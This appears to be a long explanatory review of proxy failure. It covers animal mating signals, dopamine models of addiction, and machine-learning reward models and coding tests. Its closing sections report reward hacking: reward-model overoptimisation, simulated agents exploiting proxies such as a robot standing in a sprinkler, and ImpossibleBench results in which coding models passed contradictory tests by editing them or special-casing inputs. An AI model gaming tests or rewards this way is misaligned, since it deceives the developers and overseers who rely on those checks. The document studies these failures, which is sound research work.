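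But this comparison is between streams, and a female chooses among the males in her own stream, where a male could still have more drosopterin than his diet would predict. Grether, Hudon and Endler concluded that drosopterin dilutes the information in the orange spots without removing it (quoted in McCoy, Shultz and colleagues, 2021, *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers*). The spots' saturation also depends on how much carotenoid a male takes up and on his parasites (*Genetic basis of orange spot formation in the guppy*), which supports their conclusion that the spots remain informative.

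Lizards fit the substitution idea better. Stuart-Fox, Rankin and colleagues (2021) measured 11 pigments in the skin of agamid lizards and found less carotenoid and more pteridines, the group that includes drosopterins, in less productive environments. This is what we would expect if lizards replace scarce carotenoids with pigments they make themselves. It doesn't show that females choose worse mates as a result.

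### Feathers that make the same pigment look redder

In tanagers, feather shape may be the bypass route. McCoy and colleagues studied *Ramphocelus* tanagers, tropical American songbirds whose males are brilliant red, orange or yellow and whose females are duller. They measured the colours, pigments and feather structure of museum specimens, using one male and one female from each of ten kinds. The males had more saturated colours, but the females' carotenoid readings were 95 percent of the males', as estimated with a statistical model.

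The structure of the feathers differed much more. A feather's central shaft has branches called barbs, which have finer branches called barbules. Males had wider barbs than females in 80 percent of the species. McCoy and colleagues simulated light falling on an average barb of each sex, and 74 percent more light passed through the centre of the male barb. When more light passes through the pigmented part, the same amount of pigment gives a richer colour. Many males also had barbules that stick up from the feather. In the simulations, tilting the barbules from 0 to 80 degrees cut the light reflected by the feather's structure from about 4 percent to 0.5 percent. This helps produce velvety black patches, which make the colours beside them look brighter.

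Feather structure explains only part of the difference between the sexes. Under a microscope, five of six colourful feathers from females contained melanin, a dark pigment that dulls the colour, but only one of the six from males did. When McCoy and colleagues took a female's colour, subtracted the effect of melanin and added the effect of a male barb, the result closely matched the male's colour in two species but not in a third.

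The 95 percent figure in the pigment result is also imprecise, because the instrument recorded the strength of each pigment's signal, which is only a rough guide to the amount. McCoy and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

A bigger problem is that the study compares males with females, but a female choosing a mate compares males with one another. If all the males of a species have the same wide barbs, the male with the most pigment still looks the reddest, and colour is as good a guide to health as before. The barbs mislead her only if some males have better ones for reasons unrelated to their health. The study sampled only one male per species, so it cannot show whether this happens. Growing good barbs might also require good health, and they would then be a shared route. McCoy and colleagues say more work is needed to find out.

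Structural enhancement is common. *The carotenoid redshift* describes an experiment in which yellow American goldfinch feathers turned almost transparent when researchers stopped the white tissue inside them from scattering light. *Hidden white and black feather layers enhance plumage coloration in tanagers* reports that many songbirds have a white or black layer beneath their coloured feathers that changes how the colour looks.

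### The proxy treadmill

According to McCoy and Haig, the proxy treadmill that John and colleagues see behind growing bureaucracies also operates in biology. When agents find a new way to raise a signal, the regulator can require more of it or add another signal. They illustrate this with red birds. Suppose females accept males with a redness of at least 100, and some males evolve a feather structure that adds 25 percent. A sickly male whose pigment alone would score 80 now scores 100 and passes. Females can restore the old standard by requiring 125, although this temporarily excludes healthy males who lack the structure. Once every male has it, the new threshold admits the same males as the old one. Females can also start judging a second trait, such as how vigorously a male dances.

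According to John and colleagues, the treadmill makes signalling systems unstable, larger and more elaborate. In pregnancy, higher hormone levels would illustrate escalation, and CG's extra tail would illustrate elaboration.

The treadmill also explains why signals can survive after they stop being useful. A female who ignored redness would tend to have duller sons, and other females would reject them. McCoy and Haig call a preference that persists this way "aesthetic residue". They compare it to Princeton University's attempt to limit high grades, which began in 2004. No comparable university followed, critics warned that lower grades would hurt Princeton's students in the job market, and Princeton dropped the policy in 2014.

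The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher described this trap for females much earlier, as part of what is now called runaway selection. A preference and the trait it favours are inherited together, so both can grow even if the trait is unrelated to health. The treadmill is broader because it requires only a conflict of interest between the regulator and low-quality agents. In pregnancy, for instance, a mother who stopped relying on CG would not be penalised by other females' preferences.

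The long-tailed dance fly shows what a completed round might look like. Males bring food and choose among females, and prefer those with swollen abdomens. In a related species, a swollen abdomen indicates developed eggs. But long-tailed females swallow air to inflate pouches on their abdomens, then wrap their legs around them, which hides the state of their eggs. The comparison suggests that the signal was honest before the pouches evolved, assuming the related species resembles the ancestor.

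### Why many signals stay informative

If agents always found an easy way to raise a signal, regulators would eventually do better by ignoring it. Biologists have proposed several reasons why this often does not happen.

Index signals depend physically on the quality they indicate. The conversion of yellow carotenoids from food into red ones may be an example, if it relies on the same cell machinery as the rest of a bird's metabolism. A male with faulty machinery then could not make the red pigment, although wide feather barbs might still improve his colour.

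An index is only as reliable as its physical link to the quality it indicates. Many mammals mark objects with scent, and a small animal should not be able to reach as high as a large one. Dwarf mongooses spend longer sniffing higher marks, as expected if height indicates size. But they usually do a handstand to leave a mark, and undersized males mark higher than their size would predict. McCoy and Haig suggest that once every male can do this, height indicates size again.

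Other signals may stay honest because producing them harms a weak individual more than a strong one. Suppose each unit of colour brings a male one unit of benefit in extra matings, and a colour of *s* does him *s*²/(2*q*) units of harm, where *q* is his health. His net benefit is greatest at *s* = *q*, so a male with a health of 2 displays twice as much colour as a male with a health of 1. If the harm were the same for every male, all would display the same amount, however great the harm, and colour would not indicate health.

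Suppose the same calculation includes a bypass route, a new feather structure that halves the cost of the signal. The best display then becomes 2*q*, so a male with health 1 and the structure looks the same as a male with health 2 without it. Once all males have the structure, these two males display 2 and 4, and females can tell them apart again. Costly signalling is still contested. According to John and colleagues, some researchers treat it as a scientific principle, while others consider it a mistake.

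Selection also acts on the regulators. A female who chooses a mate by a deceptive signal may have weaker offspring, so preferences for more reliable signals should spread. Some females can also adjust their preferences within their lifetimes. Grether, Kolluru and colleagues (2005) found in *Carotenoid availability affects the development of a colour-based mate preference* that female guppies' preference for carotenoid colour changes with the supply of carotenoids. But selection on regulators is weak if the males differ little in quality, and a poor signal can still be worth using if a better one takes too long to check. Fisher's process also works against more reliable preferences, because a female who ignores the deceptive signal may have sons that other females find unattractive.

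Market competition puts similar pressure on firms that reward useless work. A manager can notice the losses and change the reward within a year, whereas an inherited mating preference usually changes over generations. In both cases, a regulator that faces little competition can keep a bad proxy for a long time.

### Whether a stable signal can be presumed honest

Biologists disagree about whether to presume that a long-lasting but untested signal is reliable. In John and colleagues' account, adaptationists, who see natural selection as the main force in evolution, presume that it is reliable unless someone shows otherwise. They argue that selection would have removed females who relied on a useless signal. The ornithologist Richard Prum and others reject this presumption, following Darwin, who thought that animals could evolve preferences for beauty unrelated to an individual's fitness.

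The answer partly depends on whether the system has reached equilibrium. If females have had time to adapt to every trick males use, the signals that remain should be fairly reliable. McCoy and Haig argue that this never lasts long, because males keep evolving new tricks. John and colleagues note that researchers' conclusions often depend on which parts of a system they assume to be in equilibrium.

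Either view can explain away contrary evidence. An adaptationist who finds no link between colour and health can say researchers measured the wrong aspect of health. McCoy and Haig argue that deception may be widespread but hard to observe, since selection favours deception that goes undetected. That is plausible, but it means a lack of observed deception doesn't count against their view.

A signal's persistence is therefore weak evidence that it is honest, because Fisher's process can also preserve an uninformative signal. Correlations between signal and quality are much better evidence. McCoy and Haig acknowledge that many studies find such correlations. Carotenoid colours correlate with some measures of quality but not others. *Condition-dependent expression of pre- and postcopulatory sexual traits in guppies* cites several studies in which male guppies with more orange also had better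 sperm. To look for such correlations in the tanagers, researchers would need to compare pigment, feather structure and health across many males of the same species.

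## Addictive drugs and the brain's value signal

Mating preferences usually change over generations, but a brain can change what it seeks after a single good or bad experience. John and colleagues argue that dopamine guides these changes as a proxy for value, and that addictive drugs raise the proxy without providing the value. They believe they are the first to describe a process in the brain this way. Their account draws on well-established research, but an influential mathematical model of how drugs might raise the proxy this way has performed poorly in experiments.

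### Dopamine and competing actions

The brain can't calculate how each possible action would affect a person's health or happiness. John and colleagues suggest that when it decides what to do next, it uses dopamine, a chemical messenger between nerve cells, as one of its stand-ins for value. A burst of dopamine follows an unexpected reward and strengthens the connections between nerve cells that represent whatever led to the reward. After many such bursts, the strength of those connections reflects the average value of the action. Dopamine has more to do with wanting something than with enjoying it, so its popular name, the pleasure chemical, is misleading.

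In this account, the regulator is a circuit through the basal ganglia, the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex that selects which action takes priority. The agents are the patterns of connections that represent actions, such as eating lunch or ringing a friend, and they compete for attention, time and energy. A pattern grows stronger when dopamine follows it, even though it has no aims and can't cheat. Careless methods spread similarly among simulated laboratories, because those using them published more. The goal is the person's wellbeing, although John and colleagues say the account works equally well with evolutionary fitness as the goal.

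Eating when hungry raises dopamine and feeds the body, so it is a shared route. Cocaine is a bypass route because it acts on the dopamine signal directly. Nerve cells release dopamine into the gap between cells, and a protein called the dopamine transporter normally carries it back. Cocaine blocks the transporter, so dopamine builds up in the gap. Cocaine may also be rewarding in other ways. In *Cocaine reward and locomotion stimulation in mice with reduced dopamine transporter expression*, mice with far less of the transporter than usual still came to prefer a chamber where they had received cocaine. Nicotine and heroin raise dopamine less directly.

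Natural selection could not have prepared the brain for every chemical that raises dopamine, just as Hanoi's officials could not foresee every way to obtain a rat's tail. John and colleagues add that repeated drug use makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine. The user then needs larger doses, and food, friends and work seem less worthwhile.

### A prediction error that never reaches zero

*Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction* (2015) reports that dopamine cells fire strongly after a surprising reward and barely respond to an expected one. If an expected reward does not arrive, their firing drops below its usual level. The signal therefore resembles a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

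A good meal that arrives exactly as expected causes little dopamine release but is still worth eating, which complicates the idea that dopamine is a proxy for value. The learned value of an action, which influences whether the brain chooses it, is distinct from the dopamine burst, which changes that value. John and colleagues count both as proxies.

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, used this distinction to build a model of addiction. Suppose a rat stands at a lever, and *V* is the value it has learned to attach to being there. Pressing the lever brings a reward *R* and leads to a new situation with value *V*′. The prediction error is

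*δ* = *γ*ᵈ(*R* + *V*′) − *V*,

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 and *d* is the delay, so that later rewards count for less. After each press, *V* changes by *η* × *δ*, where *η* is the speed of learning. When *V* matches what the lever delivers, the error is zero and learning stops.

For a drug, Redish added a dopamine surge *D* that the drug causes chemically:

*δ* = max[*γ*ᵈ(*R* + *V*′) − *V* + *D*, *D*].

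The error can no longer fall below *D*, however well the animal predicts the drug. In one of his simulations, the drug brought an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. The table uses those numbers, with no delay, nothing of value after the reward, and a learning rate of one half.

| Times received | Error, natural reward | Learned value, natural reward | Error, drug | Learned value, drug |
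|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.025 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.513 | 0.769 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.256 | 0.897 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.992 | 0.025 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 2.184 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 7.184 |

For the first few doses, the drug's learned value is almost the same as food's. By the hundredth dose, it is more than twice as high, and it keeps rising by 0.0125 per dose.

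The drug's value rises without limit only because Redish set a minimum for the error, which assumes that no expectation can cancel the surge. If the surge were just added to the error, the value would reach 1.025 and stay there, because the error would then be zero. The brain would have learned that the drug is a slightly larger reward.

### What the model explains

Animals in the model choose between actions in proportion to their learned values. With the values in the table, an animal offered the drug or a natural reward of 1 would choose the drug 69 percent of the time after 100 doses and 88 percent after 500. If the natural reward were three times as large, those figures would fall to 42 and 71 percent. A larger natural reward therefore reduces drug choice at both stages, but by less after 500 doses. Redish suggests that this may explain why paying cocaine users to abstain partly works,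 and he expects payments to work best early on.

Raising the cost of a reward has a similar effect. In his simulations, adding 0.1 to the cost cut choices of a natural reward by about 15 percent but choices of the drug by only 8 percent. The model also produces a slow shift from casual to compulsive use without any change in the brain's sensitivity to dopamine.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value rises without limit, because the brain would probably compensate. So he tried a version in which each dose makes all rewards and surges 1 percent less effective. With the table's settings, the drug's value levels off at about 2.1. But after 100 doses, a natural reward of 1 is worth 0.37 and the drug's value is 1.68, so the drug is further ahead than in the original version. This fits the loss of interest in other activities that John and colleagues describe.

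The model is worse at explaining addictions that involve no drug. The review *Disordered gambling* points out that the model gives drugs a unique power to cause addiction, because only a chemical supplies the term *D*. A slot machine's wins remain surprising, but so do its losses, and under the ordinary equation the two kinds of error eventually balance out. John and colleagues want to include overeating and other harmful habits, so they need a broader mechanism.

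### Testing the model with an extra cue

Psychologists had long known of an effect called blocking, which provides a direct test. The experiment has three stages:

- An animal learns that a tone predicts a reward.
- The experimenter presents the tone and a light together, followed by the same reward.
- The experimenter tests whether the animal has learned anything about the light.

With food, the animal usually learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no prediction error to drive learning. If a drug always produces a positive error, the animal should learn about the light anyway. Redish therefore predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine.

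Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, found that blocking occurred in animals that gave themselves cocaine. This suggests that expectation can at least partly cancel the learning signal from cocaine.

How strongly this result counts against the model depends on the size of *D*. With *D* at 0.025 and the table's other settings, a light added to a fully learned tone would gain a value of 0.75 over 60 pairings, while the same light trained without the tone would gain 1.68. Animals could therefore learn less about an added cue even if the model were right, so the result counts most clearly against a large *D*. But if *D* is small, the drug's value takes many doses to rise well above that of food.

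Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, offered a different defence. Cocaine keeps dopamine in the gap between neurons for longer, but the build-up also activates receptors that make dopamine cells fire less, so cocaine might not imitate the brief bursts that carry the prediction error. Nicotine does increase those bursts, so they repeated the test with nicotine and food in 134 rats.

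In the final stage, pressing one of two levers turned on the added cue. Rats that found the cue rewarding should have pressed that lever more than half the time.

| Reward | Added cue tested without blocking | Added cue tested with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 69% of presses | 59% of presses |
| Nicotine | 55% of presses | 57% of presses |

Blocking occurred with food but apparently not with nicotine. But neither nicotine group pressed the cue's lever reliably more than half the time, so the rats had learned little about the added cue even when nothing should have blocked it. The difference between the food and nicotine results was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Jaffe and colleagues found a stronger response to the added cue among the quarter of nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue, but that group had only seven rats.

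Their defence also creates a problem for the original model, which Redish based on cocaine. He cited an experiment in which rats' dopamine rose at a cue for cocaine and again when the drug arrived, even though they had learned to expect it. This is good evidence that cocaine raises dopamine even when it is expected, but the blocking result suggests that the extra dopamine does not teach the animal as a prediction error would. According to *Disordered gambling*, tests in humans have been less clear.

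### Recordings from individual dopamine cells

In *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested another prediction of the theory. If a drug's learned value keeps growing, dopamine cells should respond much more strongly to a cue for the drug than to a cue for food. Rats heard one tone before a drop of sugar solution and another at the start of an infusion of remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid. A third tone was followed by nothing. The researchers recorded the same cells' responses to all three tones.

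The 21 dopamine cells in this comparison responded about equally to the sugar and drug tones, and more to both than to the neutral one. Yet the rats worked harder for the drug than for the sugar when each reward required more and more effort. In a second experiment, one cue signalled water and another signalled the same water plus remifentanil. Dopamine cells again responded similarly to both cues, although the rats reacted more strongly to the drug cue.

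Opioids did affect the cells. In the first experiment, cells fired more in response to the sugar tone, the sugar and even the neutral tone in rats that had received remifentanil than in rats that had never had it. Drug exposure seems to have amplified responses in general, whereas the model predicts a selective increase for the drug. Lehmann and colleagues also cite evidence that animals press a lever less after receiving a smaller drug reward than they expected. This suggests that the prediction error for a drug can be negative, which the model's minimum rules out.

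These recordings cover only male rats and one opioid, and failing to find a difference in 21 cells does not prove that the responses were identical. Even so, they are more direct evidence than a blocking experiment, where the dopamine signal is inferred from behaviour. Together with the cocaine result, they make the runaway version of the theory unlikely.

John and colleagues' account works even if the drug's learned value eventually stops rising. If a dopamine surge of 1 simply added to an ordinary reward of 1, learning would stop at a value of 2, and the brain would permanently rate the drug at twice what it should, which would be enough for a bypass route. But the recordings also count against the simplest version of their account, in which animals choose drugs over other rewards because drug cues trigger more dopamine than other cues. Something else must explain why the rats worked harder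 for remifentanil, and one possibility is that they liked it more.

### Whether addicts are making a mistake

Addiction counts as a proxy failure only if the addict's behaviour departs from some goal. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that it need not. In their theory of rational addiction, people take drugs because this maximises their satisfaction over time, with later satisfaction counting for less. An addict may stay addicted because quitting brings discomfort now and benefits only later. As John and colleagues note, this approach treats whatever people choose as what they prefer, so it assumes that proxy and goal cannot diverge.

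An assumption of this kind is hard to refute, but the theory also makes predictions. Redish argues that if addicts choose rationally, their demand for drugs should respond to price much as demand for other rewards does. His own model predicts that it should respond less as use continues. Both theories predict that users will take less cocaine when it costs more or when someone offers them money. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would have to follow the same users over time and see whether their response to price weakened.

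Addicts' own judgements are another source of evidence. Keramati and Gutkin (2012), in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, point to controlled experiments in which addicts' efforts to get a drug did not match the value they said it had for them. They propose that drugs distort the values that govern habits, while addicts' conscious estimate of the drug's value stays lower. A defender of rational addiction could object that addicts lose nothing by understating a drug's value and that people tend to give researchers respectable answers. This objection is less convincing when someone pays for treatment and repeatedly tries to stop but keeps using the drug.

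Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, criticises how economists define the goal. He argues that the brain works to keep the body stable by anticipating its needs and trading them off against one another, rather than to maximise pleasure or any other single quantity. On this view, the goal is survival and health, and satisfaction is only a proxy. If economists treat satisfaction as the goal, a market that sells ever more addictive products looks like a success.

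Sacco agrees with John and colleagues that drugs disrupt the dopamine system. But if the brain weighs many needs separately, dopamine is only one signal among several, and hunger or fatigue should limit the damage when that signal goes wrong. Most people who try a drug don't become compulsive users. This is consistent with other needs limiting drug use, though John and colleagues would also credit self-control, laws and social pressure.

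They also suggest that calling addiction a brain disease may distract from its social and economic causes. The dopamine mechanism doesn't establish this, since a medicine might correct a chemical fault. The experiments with money support it better, because in them changing people's alternatives was enough to change their drug use.

### Aspartame and the choice of goal

Sweetness is another proxy that people can raise chemically. Receptors on the tongue respond to molecules of a certain shape, and for most of human history those molecules usually came from food rich in energy. The sweetener aspartame also fits the receptors and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. A soft drink with 35 grams of sugar contains about 140 calories. Replacing the sugar with about 0.2 grams of aspartame would keep the drink equally sweet, and the aspartame would contribute less than one calorie.

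Judged by the receptors' original function, this is as clear a failure as farming rats for their tails, because the signal indicates energy that isn't there. But people who choose the drink to control their weight want the signal without the energy. John and colleagues call this proxy appropriation, in which a higher-level system exploits a lower-level proxy failure for its own ends.

| Goal | Effect of aspartame | Verdict |
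|---|---|---|
| Finding energy-rich food | Sweetness no longer indicates energy | Failure |
| Enjoying sweet drinks without the calories | Provides both | Success |
| The manufacturer's profits | Sells more drinks | Success |
| The drinker's long-term health | Depends on the long-term effects of sweeteners and on what they replace | Uncertain |

Every row is based on the same facts. Real sugar gets the opposite verdict in the first two rows because it delivers the energy that its taste indicates, and a dieter wants to avoid that energy. For someone with too much to eat, a preference for sweet food is a poor guide to health even when nobody has tampered with the signal.

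This makes it harder to accept that the account works equally well whichever goal one chooses. The choice makes no difference for a cocaine user who stops eating and loses touch with friends, because fitness, wellbeing and the user's own wishes all suffer. Aspartame affects these goals differently, so an analyst who hasn't named one can't say whether the proxy has failed. John and colleagues observe that goals leave no physical traces other than proxies, so nobody can settle the matter by examining the brain.

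For people, the natural choice of goal is what they want on reflection. By that standard, someone who takes cocaine once at a party, enjoys it and never takes it again has done much the same as the dieter. If someone wants to stop and cannot, their value signal is failing them. Many users fall between these cases. They want the drug in the evening and regret it the next morning, so whether the signal is failing them depends on which of the two wishes counts as the goal.

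## Reward models and coding tests in machine learning

In a machine-learning experiment, the researcher can choose the goal in advance, train a model on a proxy for it, and measure progress toward the goal at every stage. The researcher also controls how strongly to optimize the model for the proxy, which no one could do in Hanoi or Chicago. With drug use, by contrast, nobody can inspect the brain to find out the person's goal. The measured goal in an experiment is often itself a stand-in, but these experiments still give the clearest picture of what happens as pressure on a proxy increases.

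Feedback on the proxy, the first of John and colleagues' conditions, is always present here. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that training a deep learning model means adjusting it to improve a numerical measure, so the measure is the target by definition. The training algorithm is the regulator, and the agents are the model's patterns of behaviour, which become more common when they score well.

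### A learned score for good answers

Developers want chatbots to give helpful answers, but they have no formula for helpfulness and cannot pay people to judge every answer a model produces in training. Instead, they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer and give any answer a score. A chatbot can raise its score by giving more helpful answers, or by giving answers with other features that the reward model scores highly.

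Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to follow the goal throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to check the results.

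They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, they had the language model write *n* answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they changed the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. In both cases, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so even picking the best of 60,000 answers gives only about 10.

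As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the following formulas fit the change in gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit declines. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The second formula cannot be right at very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite as *d* approaches zero.

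The table applies the best-of-*n* formula with invented values. Both columns use α = 1, but β is 0.2 for one reward model and 0.3 for the other.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold gain, β = 0.2 | Gold gain, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

The answer that the worse reward model scores highest out of 60,000 is hardly better than one picked at random, and much worse than the one it scores highest out of ten. The proxy score kept rising in the experiments, so a developer who saw only that score would not notice the decline.

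Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. A good fit alone would prove little, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves.

### Better proxies and bigger agents

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The small reward models seem to have lacked information about what the gold model scored highly, not just more training.

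The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it gave better answers to begin with. Yet the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence against Moldoveanu's suggestion that proxies fail because agents are more sophisticated than regulators, since it covers only two model sizes and Gao and colleagues thought neither model could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They warned that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

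Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its original behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty made the model stop earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the settings they used.

Random noise in the reward model can't explain why the gold score fell, since normally distributed errors unrelated to quality would have left it rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the answers change and train a new reward model on them. By their formula, covering the same distance in *k* rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the gold score. They derived this gain by assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round, and did not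 test whether it occurs.

The gold model is also only a proxy for what people want. Human judges sometimes approve of results that only look right, as they did with a robotic hand that learned to appear to grasp a ball. The experiment leaves out this kind of failure. Its gold and proxy models may resemble each other more than a reward model resembles a person, which would make the proxy look more reliable than it is.

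### How far more data goes

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers can limit the damage by combining several reward models or by marking down answers whose scores are uncertain. Jacob Eisenstein and others, whom the paper cites, found that combining reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

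Their own experiment examined how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, a question Gao and colleagues had not clearly answered. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, and for each reward model found the value of *n* at which the gold score peaked.

The height of the peak rose roughly with the square root of log *M*. On that curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons raises the peak as much as adding the next 290,000. The pattern persisted when random errors reversed about a third of the comparisons. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root, but are less clear about the exact curve, because log *M* without the square root fits the smallest reward model about as well.

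A theoretical result explains why returns should diminish. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given question. If *K* is the permitted KL divergence, the expected gain in quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

A developer who allows little divergence leaves information in the comparisons unused. But once *K* passes the second term, increasing *K* further cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing *K* with the logarithm of the amount of data.

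This advice partly answers the argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point beforehand. A developer who has already found a safe limit for a smaller set of comparisons can use the advice to decide how much to raise the limit for a larger set. But Aouad and colleagues found each peak by consulting the gold model, and a developer has no gold model for human preferences. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges, or with reinforcement learning that changes the language model itself.

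### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

The reward models in these experiments were fairly good guides at first but became poor ones as optimisation against them increased. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define this pattern formally in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy is correlated if its correlation with the goal, *r*, is positive across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. It is hackable if the behaviour that maximises it achieves less of the goal than the base policy does.

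This definition uses the base policy to exclude measures that were never any good, since a measure that was always opposed to the goal has not been hacked. The base policy is also the baseline for harm, so a disappointing result counts as hacking only if the designer would have done better to keep that policy. In the terms used for Hanoi, a hackable proxy is one that leads to harmful over-optimisation.

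One example is a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely. People hardly ever drive like this, so ordinary traffic data would not have revealed the problem.

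Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how the goal changes when behaviour changes. If both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

gain in goal ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much more often the new policy does things that were rare under the old one. It is 1 less than the sum, over each pair of situation and action, of the pair's squared frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the old one.

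Suppose cars either block a slip road or don't, human drivers do so 1 percent of the time, and *r* is 0.8. If the new policy blocks slip roads 2 percent of the time, the term subtracted from the proxy gain is 0.06. If it blocks them half the time, the term is about 2.95, so average speed would have to rise by nearly three standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any improvement in the goal. A smaller rise may still come with an improvement, but the formula doesn't guarantee one.

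The remedy is to subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy during training. When an action becomes 1,000 times more common, the KL divergence usually used as a penalty for chatbots includes only the logarithm of that ratio, about 7, whereas χ² includes the full 1,000. The new penalty also covers the situations a policy leads to, while the usual one covers only the actions it chooses. In a simulation of diabetes care where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, giving slightly less insulin each time differed little from the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

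The table shows how much of the goal each policy achieved. The chatbot's goal was again the score from a larger reward model.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the χ² penalty | Trained on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
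| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Maximising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every simulation. The chatbot fell below its starting level, which errors unrelated to quality could not have caused, so the smaller reward model must have made its worst mistakes on bad answers. In the last simulation, a robot collected proxy reward by acting on the signal directly, much as cocaine does. It stood in a sprinkler, from where every tomato plant appeared to be watered.

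With the penalty, the policies achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose control, but only 11 percent in the pandemic simulation. A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour discourages new routes that serve the goal as well as new routes that bypass it. In Hanoi, it would have ruled out rat farms, but also any new and better way of catching rats.

These figures also use the penalty strength that worked best for the goal in each simulation, which a designer could not identify without measuring the goal. The theoretically recommended strength depends on *r*, which the designer would have to estimate from at least some observations of the goal. A slightly wrong strength may not matter much, because the χ² penalty worked reasonably well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

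### Coding tests that no correct program can pass

Programmers check their work with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. AI developers use these tests to train and evaluate coding models. Passing a test is usually good evidence that the program works, but a model can also pass by editing the test or by writing a program that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers. Ordinary test results do not distinguish these passes from those earned by solving the problem.

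*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by removing every honest way to pass the tests. The researchers took tasks from two existing sets of programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected answer changed and one with an added test that contradicts an existing one. They told the models to put the instructions first and not to edit the tests, so a model could pass only by bypassing the goal.

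The models often passed tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software with many files. The last column shows the results when the models could also stop and hand a faulty task to a person.

| Model | One answer changed | Contradictory tests | Contradictory tests, with the option to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% | Much smaller reduction |

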